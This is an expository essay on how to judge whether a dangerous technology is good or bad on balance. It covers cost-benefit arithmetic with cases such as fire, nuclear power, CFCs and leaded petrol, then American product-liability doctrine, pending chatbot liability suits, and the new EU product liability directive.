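The most formal version of this view is cost-benefit analysis, which Hansson (2010), in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, describes as a set of techniques for weighing advantages against disadvantages in numbers, usually sums of money. Some courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether a product is defective. Philosophers have often attacked the method, though Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, thought the idea neither a moral outrage nor a conceptual absurdity. Critics object most often to putting a monetary value on human life. Hansson replies that this value is the most that society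 does pay, or ought to pay, to save a life, and not a price at which anyone can buy the right to kill a person.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a technology causes a loss *L* with probability *p*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. Its expected value is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

This is negative when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when

*L*/*B* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

If *p* is 10%, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The expected value is therefore negative only if the loss is more than nine times the benefit.

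Suppose a town is considering a dam that will bring in $10 million if it holds, and engineers estimate a 10% chance that it will fail. If a failure would cost $50 million, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or a gain of $4 million. If a failure would cost $120 million, the expected value is 9 − 12, or a loss of $3 million. The town would break even, on average, if a failure cost $90 million.

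| Probability of the loss | Loss at which the technology breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 times the benefit |
| 10% | 9 times the benefit |
| 1% | 99 times the benefit |
| 0.1% | 999 times the benefit |

The formula compares the dam with doing nothing, which is valued at zero. Suppose the town could instead buy electricity from a neighbour and be sure of gaining $5 million. The dam that could cause $50 million of damage is worth $4 million more than doing nothing but $1 million less than buying the electricity. Whether it is good or bad on balance therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with.

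The result also depends heavily on *p*, which people seldom know well for a new technology. If the engineers can't tell whether the chance of failure is 1% or 0.1%, the break-even loss could be anything from $990 million to almost $10 billion. The formula gives no extra weight to disasters, so a town that dreads a flood might refuse the dam even if the possible loss is well below the break-even figure. It also leaves out the value of waiting to learn more before building.

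### An account for fire

Fire is dangerous, and it still kills very large numbers of people. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that smoke from household fuels killed 2.9 million people in 2021, including more than 309,000 children under five. Over half of the 2.9 million died of heart disease or stroke. Burns of all kinds, including scalds, kill an estimated 180,000 people a year. Smoke kills about sixteen times as many people as burns do, although most parents are probably thinking of burns when they warn a child about fire.

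About 2.1 billion people cook on open fires or inefficient stoves that burn wood, dung, crop waste, coal or kerosene. The smoke causes roughly 1.4 deaths a year for every 1,000 people who cook this way.

The benefits of fire include cooked food, warm houses, metalwork, bricks, glass and everything people make with metal tools. Nobody has a credible total for these benefits, but comparing fire with no fire at all doesn't require one. Smoke and burns together kill about one person in 2,700 each year. If giving up fire killed more people than that, through cold, hunger and the loss of nearly every tool, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Adding the deaths from outdoor air pollution, some of which has nothing to do with burning, raises the figure to about one in 1,200. Giving up fire would very probably kill a larger share of people than that in the first winter, so fire is good on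 balance compared with no fire.

For a family with an affordable and reliable electricity supply, however, an open fire in the kitchen is bad on balance. An electric stove would also give them a hot dinner, and WHO classes electricity as clean at the point of use, so the fire has little extra benefit to outweigh its smoke.

More than 750 million people have no electricity, and even families with a modern stove often still cook over a fire. Think Global Health, an online magazine, describes households that boil water on gas or electricity but bake flatbreads over wood. The claim that cooking fires are bad is therefore true of only some kitchens, and it is too vague to assess until the speaker names an alternative.

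### Nuclear power and coal

"Clean at the point of use" means clean in the kitchen. If the electricity comes from a coal-fired power station, people living nearby breathe some of its smoke. If it comes from a nuclear reactor, they may worry about an accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima.

In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, the statistics website Our World in Data compares how many people each source kills per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as a European town of 150,000 people uses in a year. Coal kills 24.6, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power kills about 0.03. If the town ran entirely on coal, about 25 people would die early every year, compared with one every 33 years if it ran entirely on nuclear power. Nuclear power is more feared but much safer, even though a reactor core is a far greater hazard than a heap of coal, because reactors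 seldom release their radioactive material, while coal plants pollute the air whenever they run.

The nuclear figure is an assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. Estimates of the Chernobyl toll vary widely, but even if the accident killed a hundred times as many people as assumed, the nuclear rate would rise to about 0.47, around a fiftieth of the coal rate. The coal figure is probably too low, because it comes from a 2007 study of European plants with strict pollution controls. Our World in Data thinks the true global rate may be four to nine times higher.

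Past death rates can mislead when most of the harm comes from rare disasters. Hydropower has killed 1.3 people per terawatt-hour since 1965, almost all of them in 1975, when the Banqiao Dam in China failed and about 171,000 people died. Without that event, the rate would be 0.04. A nuclear accident much worse than any so far might also be possible. But it would have to kill about 2.4 million people to raise nuclear power's death rate since 1965 to coal's, so the comparison between the two is fairly secure.

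A full account of nuclear power would include the cost of building reactors, their waste, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the effect on the climate. Coal is more than a hundred times worse for the climate per unit of electricity. People who think a technology is very risky also tend to think it is less useful, so fear of reactors may lead them to underestimate the benefits too.

Coal is bad on balance compared with nuclear power, at least in terms of deaths, but it may be good on balance compared with a cooking fire. Coal kills about 0.17 people per 1,000 each year in the town that runs on it, while smoky cooking fuels kill roughly 1.4 per 1,000 of the people who cook with them. The comparison is rough, because coal plants outside Europe are often dirtier, while poor households use much less electricity than European ones. Still, a village that replaced its fires with electric stoves could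 well save lives even if all its electricity came from coal.

### CFC refrigerants

Early refrigerators were dangerous to the people who owned them. Nearly all early refrigerants were flammable, toxic or both, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Refrigerant Safety*. In *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators*, Kegel, McNally and Pope (1929) wrote that methyl chloride poisoning had been so rare that textbooks barely mentioned it, but that mechanical refrigeration had since brought this and other toxic gases into widespread use.

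The American chemist Thomas Midgley took on the task of finding a safer refrigerant in 1926. Within three days of starting, he and his colleagues had made a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A guinea pig that breathed it was unharmed. A second test killed the animal, because water in one of the ingredients had produced the poison gas phosgene. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the purified compound before an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, showing that it was neither very toxic nor flammable.

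CFCs were clearly better than the gases they replaced, judging by the evidence available in 1930. But the stability that made them safe in a kitchen also let them reach the stratosphere intact. There they released chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. According to the EPA, close to half a century passed after CFCs were introduced before this harm was recognized.

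Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. The UN weather agency, WMO (2026), reported that the Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst point in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010. One mild year could be due to the weather, but the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, in *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026), notes that it was the second year in a row with a hole well below that average. The head of the WMO expects a full recovery within a few decades.

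It is hard to say whether CFCs were worse on balance than the gases they replaced. Phillips, in *Du Pont Introduces Freon*, suggests only that CFCs may have created a greater long-term hazard. Settling this would require estimating how many people methyl chloride and similar gases would have poisoned as refrigerators spread to hundreds of millions of homes. CFCs are clearly worse, though, than the later refrigerants that don't damage the ozone layer.

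Midgley left damage to the ozone layer out of his weighing because nobody knew about it. Weighing can therefore give the wrong answer even when everyone does it honestly. That doesn't show it was wrong to release CFCs in 1930, since whether a technology is wrong to build depends partly on what people could have known at the time. But it is reasonable to ask whether anyone should have investigated where such a stable gas would go when it leaked.

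### Leaded petrol

Midgley had already helped create another disaster, but people knew about that danger early on. Petrol engines of the time suffered from "knocking", in which the fuel ignites too soon, wasting power and damaging the engine. In 1921 Midgley found that adding a lead compound to the petrol prevented it. Leaded petrol was good of its kind, because it did what its makers wanted. An essay from the University of Houston credits it with allowing the modern car engine to evolve.

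Leaded petrol also released lead into the air that other people breathed. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, and 117 countries still used it in 2002. Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021. In *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that ending leaded petrol would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. It also cited studies suggesting that the lead had lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points. UNEP led the campaign against leaded petrol, so it had some reason to choose high estimates. But even a tenth as many deaths would be 120,000 a year.

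The benefit to weigh against those deaths is the advantage of leaded petrol over the next best way to stop engines knocking, not the whole value of driving. According to *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), in the newsletter Changing Lanes, Midgley had already shown that ethanol would work, but General Motors preferred lead because it couldn't patent ethanol. Alfred Sloan, who ran the company, claimed that America didn't have enough spare grain to make the ethanol. If he was right, the real alternative in the 1920s was a less efficient engine, and leaded petrol had a larger benefit than its critics allow. But most rich countries had banned it by the 1980s and people there went on driving, so by then, at the latest, it was bad on balance.

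The physician Alice Hamilton warned in 1925 that leaded petrol was a public health hazard. People who weigh dangers can therefore also go wrong by ignoring a danger they were warned about, especially when they benefit and the harm falls on other people.

### When one person gains and another loses

Suppose leaded petrol saves each of a town's 900 drivers $100 a year, or $90,000 in total. It also harms 100 children who live beside the main road, and analysts value the harm at $500 per child, or $50,000 in total. The savings exceed the harm by $40,000, but this doesn't help the children.

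Hansson explains that analysts who use this sum assume both that they can compare a driver's gain with a child's loss and that the gain can make up for the loss. These assumptions are separate, because someone can agree that the drivers gain more than the children lose and still deny that the gain makes up for the children's loss.

One alternative is to weigh benefits and harms separately for each person and to accept a technology only if everybody gains more than they lose. Hansson says that mainstream economics has favoured this approach since the 1930s, which puts mainstream economics at odds with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Leaded petrol would fail this test, but so would almost every other technology. For example, a new railway makes some people's gardens noisier, and any one of those people could block it.

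Defenders of weighing have better replies. The drivers could pay each child $500 and still have $40,000 left between them. The objection loses much of its force if they actually pay, though money can't restore a child's IQ. But the children are no better off if the drivers could pay and don't. Analysts can also give more weight to losses that fall on children or the poor. If the children's losses count double, the total becomes 90,000 − 100,000, and the town is $10,000 behind. The verdict then depends on the weight, which someone has to justify.

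Defenders can also point out that people who lose from one technology usually gain from others, so most people gain more than they lose over a lifetime. This is plausible for railway noise, but less so for a family too poor to move, who may live beside both the main road and the power station. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a positive total is always enough. It doesn't show that totals are irrelevant, because a technology that harms the children and saves the drivers only $10 each is even harder to justify.

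### People who never agreed

A logger who uses a chainsaw has usually accepted the danger in return for his wages, but children beside a road have not accepted the danger they face. An analyst who values every death equally ignores this difference.

Hansson's example is an American standard for arsenic in drinking water. To put a value on the lives it would save, the EPA used studies of how much extra pay male workers receive for dangerous jobs. Roughly speaking, if each of 10,000 workers accepts an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year for an extra $900, together they receive $9 million for one expected death, and the analyst values a life at $9 million. But these workers chose their jobs and were paid for the risk, while people who drink tap water may not know that it contains arsenic. Hansson thinks it may be justified to spend more on protecting people from risks they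 can't avoid than from risks they could easily avoid.

Analysts can reply that consent belongs in the calculation too. *Cost-benefit analysis* (Oxford University Press) quotes Hansson's suggestion that analysts could include moral duties by giving violations a negative weight. If exposing each child without consent adds a cost of $600, the town's original gain of $40,000 becomes a loss of $20,000.

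Many people who believe in rights will find this unsatisfying, because if the petrol saved each driver $200 instead of $100, the total would be positive again even with the penalty. They would say that drivers can't acquire a right to poison children by saving more money. An analyst could make the penalty infinite, but that would give every resident a veto over driving, even on unleaded petrol. A large but finite penalty is more practical, but those who prefer it have to accept that a big enough benefit can justify imposing a danger on someone who refuses it. Most people seem to accept this about ambulances that speed through towns.

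Consent can also be weaker than it looks. A woman who cooks over a wood fire chooses to light it, but if she has no electricity and can't afford gas, an analyst can infer little from that choice about whether she accepts the smoke.

### Deciding what the technology caused

Nearly all the 2,314 deaths in the Fukushima figure resulted from the evacuation, not from radiation. Many were elderly people who died after leaving hospitals and care homes. Someone who blames the reactor will count these deaths, because nobody would have evacuated without the accident, but someone who blames the officials and thinks many residents would have been safer at home may not. Excluding them would reduce the death rate for nuclear power to less than a fifth of the usual figure.

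Similar problems arise for safer technologies. The accident database behind the figures for solar power includes a water tank that burst during a test at a solar factory, and Our World in Data is unsure whether such deaths should count against solar power. Even careful counts of the same harm can differ. *Dirty household air is still killing millions globally despite progress*, from the news site EHN, reports an estimate of 3.1 million deaths from household air pollution in 2021, close to WHO's 2.9 million. But that estimate includes more than 500,000 young children, compared with WHO's 309,000.

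A defender of weighing can answer that the alternative largely determines which effects to count. An analyst who compares a fire with an electric stove should count only what would change if the family switched. That includes the smoke but not steel, which would still exist. This answer works well when the alternative is specific, but badly for "no fire at all", because nobody can describe such a world in enough detail to say who would be alive in it. Fire's benefits are so large that the verdict doesn't depend on those details, but most disputed technologies are harder to judge.

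Some harms are also left out because they are hard to measure. Hansson mentions social isolation and cultural impoverishment. If one technology kills a countable number of people and another slowly makes people lonelier, an analysis that includes only numbers will favour the second. Analysts reply that they could include everything, or that they only meant their analysis to cover part of the decision. Hansson remarks that people cite all-inclusive analyses in defence of the method much more often than they carry them out. Calling an analysis partial is more honest, but then its total can't show by itself that a technology is good or bad on balance.

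### Losses that nobody can undo

The ozone layer will probably recover, but an extinct species will not come back. Expressing ozone damage and extinction as sums of money makes them look like the same kind of loss. Hansson writes that there is no definite answer to how much human suffering corresponds to the extinction of an antelope species. He adds that the difficulty doesn't come from money. A government that has to choose between a mine and the antelopes must compare them somehow, and cost-benefit analysis at least makes the comparison visible.

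The usual way of adding up future losses can make permanent ones look surprisingly small, however. Analysts generally *discount* future losses, counting a loss for less the later it comes. At a rate of 3% a year, an annual loss of $1 million that lasts for ten years counts as about $8.5 million today. If the same loss goes on forever, it counts as about $33 million, only about four times as much. At 1%, the permanent loss would count as $100 million. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether the mine goes ahead, which readers can't tell from the total alone.

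A permanent loss also takes away the chance to correct a mistake. When scientists discovered what CFCs were doing, governments could still phase them out and wait for the ozone to return. Banning lead, however, protected later children but couldn't help those who had already breathed it. An analyst can address part of this problem by using a lower discount rate, and more of it by reporting irreversible losses separately from the total. Hansson thinks several difficulties with cost-benefit analysis become much less serious if people treat it as one of several inputs to a decision.

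## The view that danger is a fault only when it is unreasonable

Courts have had to separate the dangers that make a product defective from the dangers that simply come with it, because a judge must decide whether a manufacturer has to pay an injured man. She can't put off the decision the way a government can delay one about a mine while analysts argue over what an antelope is worth. Courts usually hold that danger is a fault only when it is unreasonable. A cook who cuts her finger on a sharp knife has no claim against its maker, but she may have one if the blade flew out of the handle.

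### Good whiskey and bad whiskey

The best-known American version of this rule is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute issued in 1965. The institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, summarizes branches of the law, in this case torts, or civil wrongs. Its summaries are not binding until a court or legislature adopts them, but in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, Toke (1996) counted 37 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had adopted section 402A.

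Under section 402A, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user must pay for the injury or property damage that results. Lawyers call this *strict liability* because the seller must pay even if it took every possible care.

The drafters explained "unreasonably dangerous" in a note called comment i, which InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints. A product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what people in the community generally know. Buyers know that whiskey can make them drunk, so good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it does so and is especially dangerous to alcoholics. Whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a by-product of fermentation, is unreasonably dangerous because buyers don't expect the oil. Similarly, good butter is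 not unreasonably dangerous merely because it may clog the arteries, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil is.

A plaintiff has to show both that something is wrong with the product and that the fault makes it unreasonably dangerous. Neither watered-down whiskey, whose fault doesn't make it dangerous, nor strong, pure whiskey, which is dangerous but has nothing wrong with it, meets this test. Contaminated whiskey is bad *because* it is more dangerous than whiskey is supposed to be.

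The drafters applied the same rule to tobacco, where it is harder to accept. They wrote that good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. Under this test, a danger that everybody knows about doesn't make a product unreasonably dangerous, however many people it kills. A court that finds a cigarette free of defects has compared it with what smokers expect of cigarettes, without deciding whether cigarettes do more good than harm.

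Strict liability also separates judgement of the product from judgement of the people who made it. If a jar of mayonnaise has a piece of glass in it, a court can find the jar defective without finding that anyone at the factory did anything wrong.

### Products that nobody can make safe

Some products are useful and dangerous, and nobody knows how to remove the danger. The drafters dealt with them in comment k, which *Generic Product Risks* (Page, 1983) quotes in full. Their main example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which quite often seriously harmed people who received it. But untreated rabies almost always kills, so doctors were right to use the vaccine. The drafters concluded that a properly prepared dose, sold with a proper warning, was neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous.

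A missing warning can change that verdict. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Unreasonably Dangerous* (2016) quotes a court's reasoning that asbestos insulation could be useful enough to justify selling it and still be unreasonably dangerous without an adequate warning, because a worker has a right to decide whether to expose himself to the risk. The court thus treated the worker's consent as a separate consideration from the balance of risk and usefulness.

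Page finds comment k too ambiguous to settle many cases, and he distinguishes between risks that it treats alike. A knife must be sharp to cut, so nobody could remove the danger without making the knife useless. By contrast, doctors routinely prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and in 1971 researchers linked it to vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The cancer risk did not help the drug work, and its makers would gladly have removed it. Page argues that manufacturers should pay for the harm from such risks even if nobody knew of them when the product went on sale. He reasons that this would give companies a modest incentive to improve safety, and that consumers were justified in expecting a safer product.

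Most courts disagreed with Page and made companies pay only for hazards that reasonable care would have uncovered. The Supreme Court of New Jersey sided with him in a 1982 asbestos case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, reasoning that the asbestos was unsafe even if the danger was unknown at the time. According to the New Jersey Courts, many people thought the decision went too far, and later rulings retreated from it. The court was surely right that asbestos was just as dangerous before anybody knew. But that doesn't settle whether a company should pay for hazards it could not have known about, which depends on what is fair to the company and its victims.

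### Three kinds of defect and two tests for design

In 1997 the American Law Institute replaced section 402A with a new summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which sorts defects into three kinds. A table saw that leaves the factory with a cracked blade has a *manufacturing defect*, because it departs from its maker's plans. A saw whose blade keeps spinning for ten seconds after the user switches it off may have a *warning defect* if it carries no notice of this. A saw has a *design defect* if it matches the plans exactly but the plans are at fault.

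Design is the hardest of these to judge. A jury can compare the cracked blade with sound blades from the same factory, but every saw built to a bad plan has the same flaw, so the jury needs another standard. The Supreme Court of New Jersey remarked in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983) that the word "defect" in such cases states a conclusion without providing a test for reaching it.

One standard is what an ordinary consumer expects, as in comment i. It works well when a product fails in a way that anybody can recognize. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, gives the example of a gun that fires in its owner's hand when he hasn't touched the trigger, which anyone can tell is a failure without tracing the fault.

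The consumer-expectations test works badly for obvious dangers. Anyone who buys a saw with a bare blade expects a bare blade, so the more obvious the danger, the weaker the buyer's claim. The test also works badly for complicated products, because buyers have no settled idea of how a car roof should fold in a crash. Justice Clifford, who agreed with the result in *O'Brien*, complained that consumers don't have enough information to know what to expect.

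The other standard is the *risk-utility test*, under which the jury considers whether a safer, feasible design would have been worth its cost. California's Supreme Court decided in 1978 that a plaintiff could win on either test. The Third Restatement makes risk-utility the main test for design and treats expectations as one factor in it. The New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-1*, a set of model jury instructions, advises judges that they should usually leave out the expectations test.

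### A saw with a brake

Suppose a manufacturer sells a table saw without a brake that automatically stops the blade when it touches skin. Over the life of the saws, one in 100 seriously injures somebody's hand, and each injury costs $30,000 in treatment, lost wages and pain. The brake would cut the injuries to one in 1,000 saws. It would add $150 to the price, and owners would spend an average of $40 on replacement parts.

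| Per saw | Without the brake | With the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of injuries | $30,000 ÷ 100 = $300 | $30,000 ÷ 1,000 = $30 |
| Cost of the brake and parts | $0 | $190 |
| Total | $300 | $220 |

The brake prevents $270 worth of injuries for $190, so leaving it out makes the saw defective. If the brake and its parts cost $350, the saw would not be defective without it. A small saw for hobbyists that injured only one owner in 500 would also not be defective without the $190 brake, because the brake would prevent at most $60 worth of injuries.

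The table leaves out the usefulness of sawing wood because both saws cut equally well. This makes the calculation much easier than adding up everything that fire has done for people. The saw with the brake is still dangerous, since it injures one owner in 1,000, but that danger isn't a defect unless somebody can show a further improvement worth its cost. Green points out that engineers could build cars like tanks and prevent almost all of the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. Hardly anybody would call an ordinary car defective for that reason.

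The alternative design also has to be safer overall. If the brake threw out fragments that caused another $290 worth of injuries per saw, the total harm would rise from $300 to $320. A man who lost his fingers to the saw without a brake would then lose his case, even if a brake would have saved them. The plaintiff must also show that the alternative was feasible when the manufacturer sold the saw, though Toke notes that he can do this through an expert witness, without building the alternative himself. So if two identical saws are sold twenty years apart, it's possible for only the later one to be defective, even though both are equally dangerous.

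Critics of the Third Restatement, such as the law professor Ellen Wertheimer, object that it burdens injured people by making them prove that a better design existed. Green answers that nobody can weigh the risks and usefulness of a design without an alternative to compare it with. He is right that the jury needs a comparison, but it could compare the saw with having no saw at all rather than with another saw.

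### The swimming pool case

The Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed a comparison of this kind in *O'Brien*. In 1974 Gary O'Brien, who was 23, arrived uninvited at a neighbour's house and dived into an above-ground pool, either from a platform beside it or from the roof of an eight-foot garage. The water was about three and a half feet deep. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and he hit his head and was seriously injured. A decal on the outside of the pool warned "DO NOT DIVE" in letters half an inch high.

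O'Brien's expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex used in in-ground pools, but admitted he knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything but vinyl. The manufacturer's expert replied that slipperiness was a safety feature because it let a diver's arms glide forward and kept his head off the bottom. The trial judge allowed the jury to consider only the warning. The jurors put 15% of the blame on the manufacturer and 85% on O'Brien, so he recovered nothing.

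The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the jury should have considered the design as well, and that O'Brien did not have to prove that a safer one existed. Even if nobody could make a better bottom for such pools, the jury might have found that their risks outweighed their usefulness. The court gave a list of seven factors to consider:

- how useful the product is
- how likely and how serious the injuries are
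- whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
- whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive
- whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
- whether users are likely to know about it
- whether the maker could spread the loss through prices or insurance.

The last factor concerns who can best afford the accident, not how dangerous or how good a pool is. This suggests that when a court calls a product "defective", it is partly deciding who should pay.

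The court in *O'Brien* never found the pool defective, although later writers often cite the case as an example of a court condemning a whole category of product. The evidence that no safer version existed was also weaker than the legal argument assumed. One of the manufacturer's employees had testified that the liner could have been thicker and more deeply embossed, which might have made it less slippery.

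### The retreat from liability for whole categories

Toke found only two other American decisions that went as far. In 1985 Maryland's highest court allowed victims of crime to sue the makers of "Saturday Night Specials", which are cheap, easily hidden handguns. The court rejected the risk-utility test and relied on its view that the guns were used chiefly in crime, and so came close to calling them bad in purpose. In 1986 Louisiana's Supreme Court decided that a product such as asbestos could be "unreasonably dangerous per se", meaning that its danger outweighed its usefulness whether or not anyone could have foreseen the danger.

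Legislators overturned all three decisions within about four years, and other courts refused to follow them. The Supreme Court of Washington rejected a claim that small trail bikes for children were too dangerous to sell, and said that the decision should be left to a legislature, which can hold public hearings. A federal court in Texas called a similar argument about handguns "delightfully nonsensical".

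Some plaintiffs instead relied on the rule for *abnormally dangerous activities*. American courts treat blasting as one, so a company that sets off explosives in a city has to pay for the damage even if it does everything correctly. Tort law can therefore make people pay for danger alone, with no defect. But courts have mostly kept this rule for unusual activities on land, such as storing explosives, and have refused to apply it to companies that make and sell common products.

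The Third Restatement largely confirmed the retreat. It says that alcohol, firearms and above-ground pools are defective only if they have a fault in manufacture, design or warning, and that legislatures and agencies are usually better placed to decide whether such products should be sold. It leaves a narrow exception for a design that is "manifestly unreasonable" because it is very dangerous and has little social value. Toke wanted the American Law Institute to delete the exception from its draft, partly because the drafters could find no real product that fell under it, but the institute kept it.

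New Jersey's legislature wrote a stricter version into the 1987 statute that overturned *O'Brien*. A plaintiff there who can't show a safer alternative must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the product is extremely unsafe, that it has little or no use, and that it either has dangers ordinary users wouldn't know about or threatens serious injury to other people. A swimming pool plainly doesn't meet these conditions. A better candidate is a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets, an example invented by Justice Schreiber, who dissented in part from *O'Brien*. Children have plenty of other toys, and a pellet can put out the eye of a child who isn't playing with the gun.

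### Should a jury decide?

Supporters of liability for whole categories of products argue that buyers often can't judge extreme risks sensibly. They add that a manufacturer who has to pay for injuries will raise its price, so that fewer people buy the product and those who do share the cost of the injuries. The majority in *O'Brien* also worried that if a warning were enough whenever no safer design existed, a company could avoid liability by adding a warning label, no matter how many people its product killed.

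Schreiber thought juries were the wrong people to judge a whole class of products. Jurors see one injured person and hear evidence about one accident, and their verdict sets no precedent, so different juries could reach opposite conclusions about vinyl pools. Toke adds an argument from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who compared some problems to a spider's web, where pulling on one strand shifts the tension in all the others. A decision about pools affects families, builders, insurers and public baths. A court can only find for one side, while a legislature can require fences, set a minimum depth or pay for swimming lessons.

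These are good reasons for courts to be cautious, but Toke makes too much of legislators overturning the three decisions. He takes it as a sign that such questions belong to legislatures alone, when it could equally show that legislators disliked the results. They also acted quickly, which suggests that a court's mistake in this area is fairly easy to correct. Legislators may also do nothing about a dangerous product for decades.

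Whether this kind of liability amounts to a ban, as opponents often say it does, depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a pool costs $1,000 and one pool in 20,000 leaves somebody paralysed, at a cost of $2 million. If the maker had to pay for every accident, it would need to add $100 to the price of each pool, and many families would still buy one. A product would disappear if its injuries cost more than buyers would pay for it. Critics worry most about that outcome, but it would also be the easiest to defend, provided the injuries are counted correctly.

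### Chatbots in American courts

To bring a product claim over an AI system, a person first has to persuade a court that the system is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character A.I., an app where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that its design was defective. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability covers tangible goods, not software.

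In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she accepted the app as a product so long as the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so she did not rule on whether the app was defective.

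Her line between design and expression is easy to apply to some complaints, such as those about the lack of an age check (design) or the plot of a story (expression). But a chatbot's replies depend on how engineers trained it, so a complaint about what it tells a lonely teenager seems to be about both. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech organization FIRE, criticizes the judge for analysing the constitutional question only cursorily. She had written that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, was sceptical too. He thought that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits might destroy the AI industry.

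The question was still open in late 2026. OpenAI faces three suits in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported in October that the company had argued ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in late November that the company had again asked the court to dismiss them.

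The attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, took a different approach on 14 October 2026, when they sued OpenAI separately but in coordination. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share large identical passages. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states accuse OpenAI of telling customers that ChatGPT was safe when its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. A claim that a company misled its customers doesn't have to depend on whether its software counts as a product.

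If courts do treat chatbots as products, the usual tests will need some adjustment. A jury can't easily find a manufacturing defect in a harmful reply, because no plan lists the replies the chatbot should give. The consumer-expectations test is also hard to apply, because users have had little time to form expectations. The risk-utility test looks more promising. A plaintiff might propose a chatbot that ends any conversation about suicide and gives the number of a crisis line. As with the saw's brake, he would have to show that this design was safer overall, and the company might answer that some users in despair would be worse off if the conversation stopped. Neither side could settle that without evidence about what users do next.

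### The European directive

In the European Union, legislators have answered the first question themselves. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). It excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

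A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists factors a court should now consider, including cybersecurity, the effects of updates, and a product's ability to keep learning after release. The word "entitled" makes this test stronger than the one in comment i. If everybody came to expect dangerous medical advice from chatbots, an American court that relied on ordinary expectations might not find the chatbots defective, but a European court could still hold that users were entitled to better advice.

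Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they do have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That is difficult for someone who can't examine the software, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that under Germany's version, a court will presume the product is defective if the defendant disobeys such an order. A software company, unlike a distiller, can also change its product after selling it, and it remains responsible for any defects its updates introduce.

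Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and their progress varied. Germany published its act on 27 October. At about the same time, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage. Ireland's enterprise department said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that the government hadn't published a draft. The new rules cover only products that reach the market from 9 December, so courts will apply both the old and new rules for about ten years. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products too, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

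### Harms that rarely reach a court

Courts using these rules can call a product dangerous without condemning it, and they explain their reasons, so a manufacturer that loses can learn, for example, which brake it should have fitted. But the rules cover injuries to people and damage to property. The European directive adds medically recognized psychological harm and the loss of personal data, and only individuals can claim under it. A loaded die works as its maker intended and injures nobody, so it has no defect in manufacture, design or warning. A hiring program that passes over women injures nobody physically and damages no property. Other laws may forbid both products, but courts can do little about either under product liability law.

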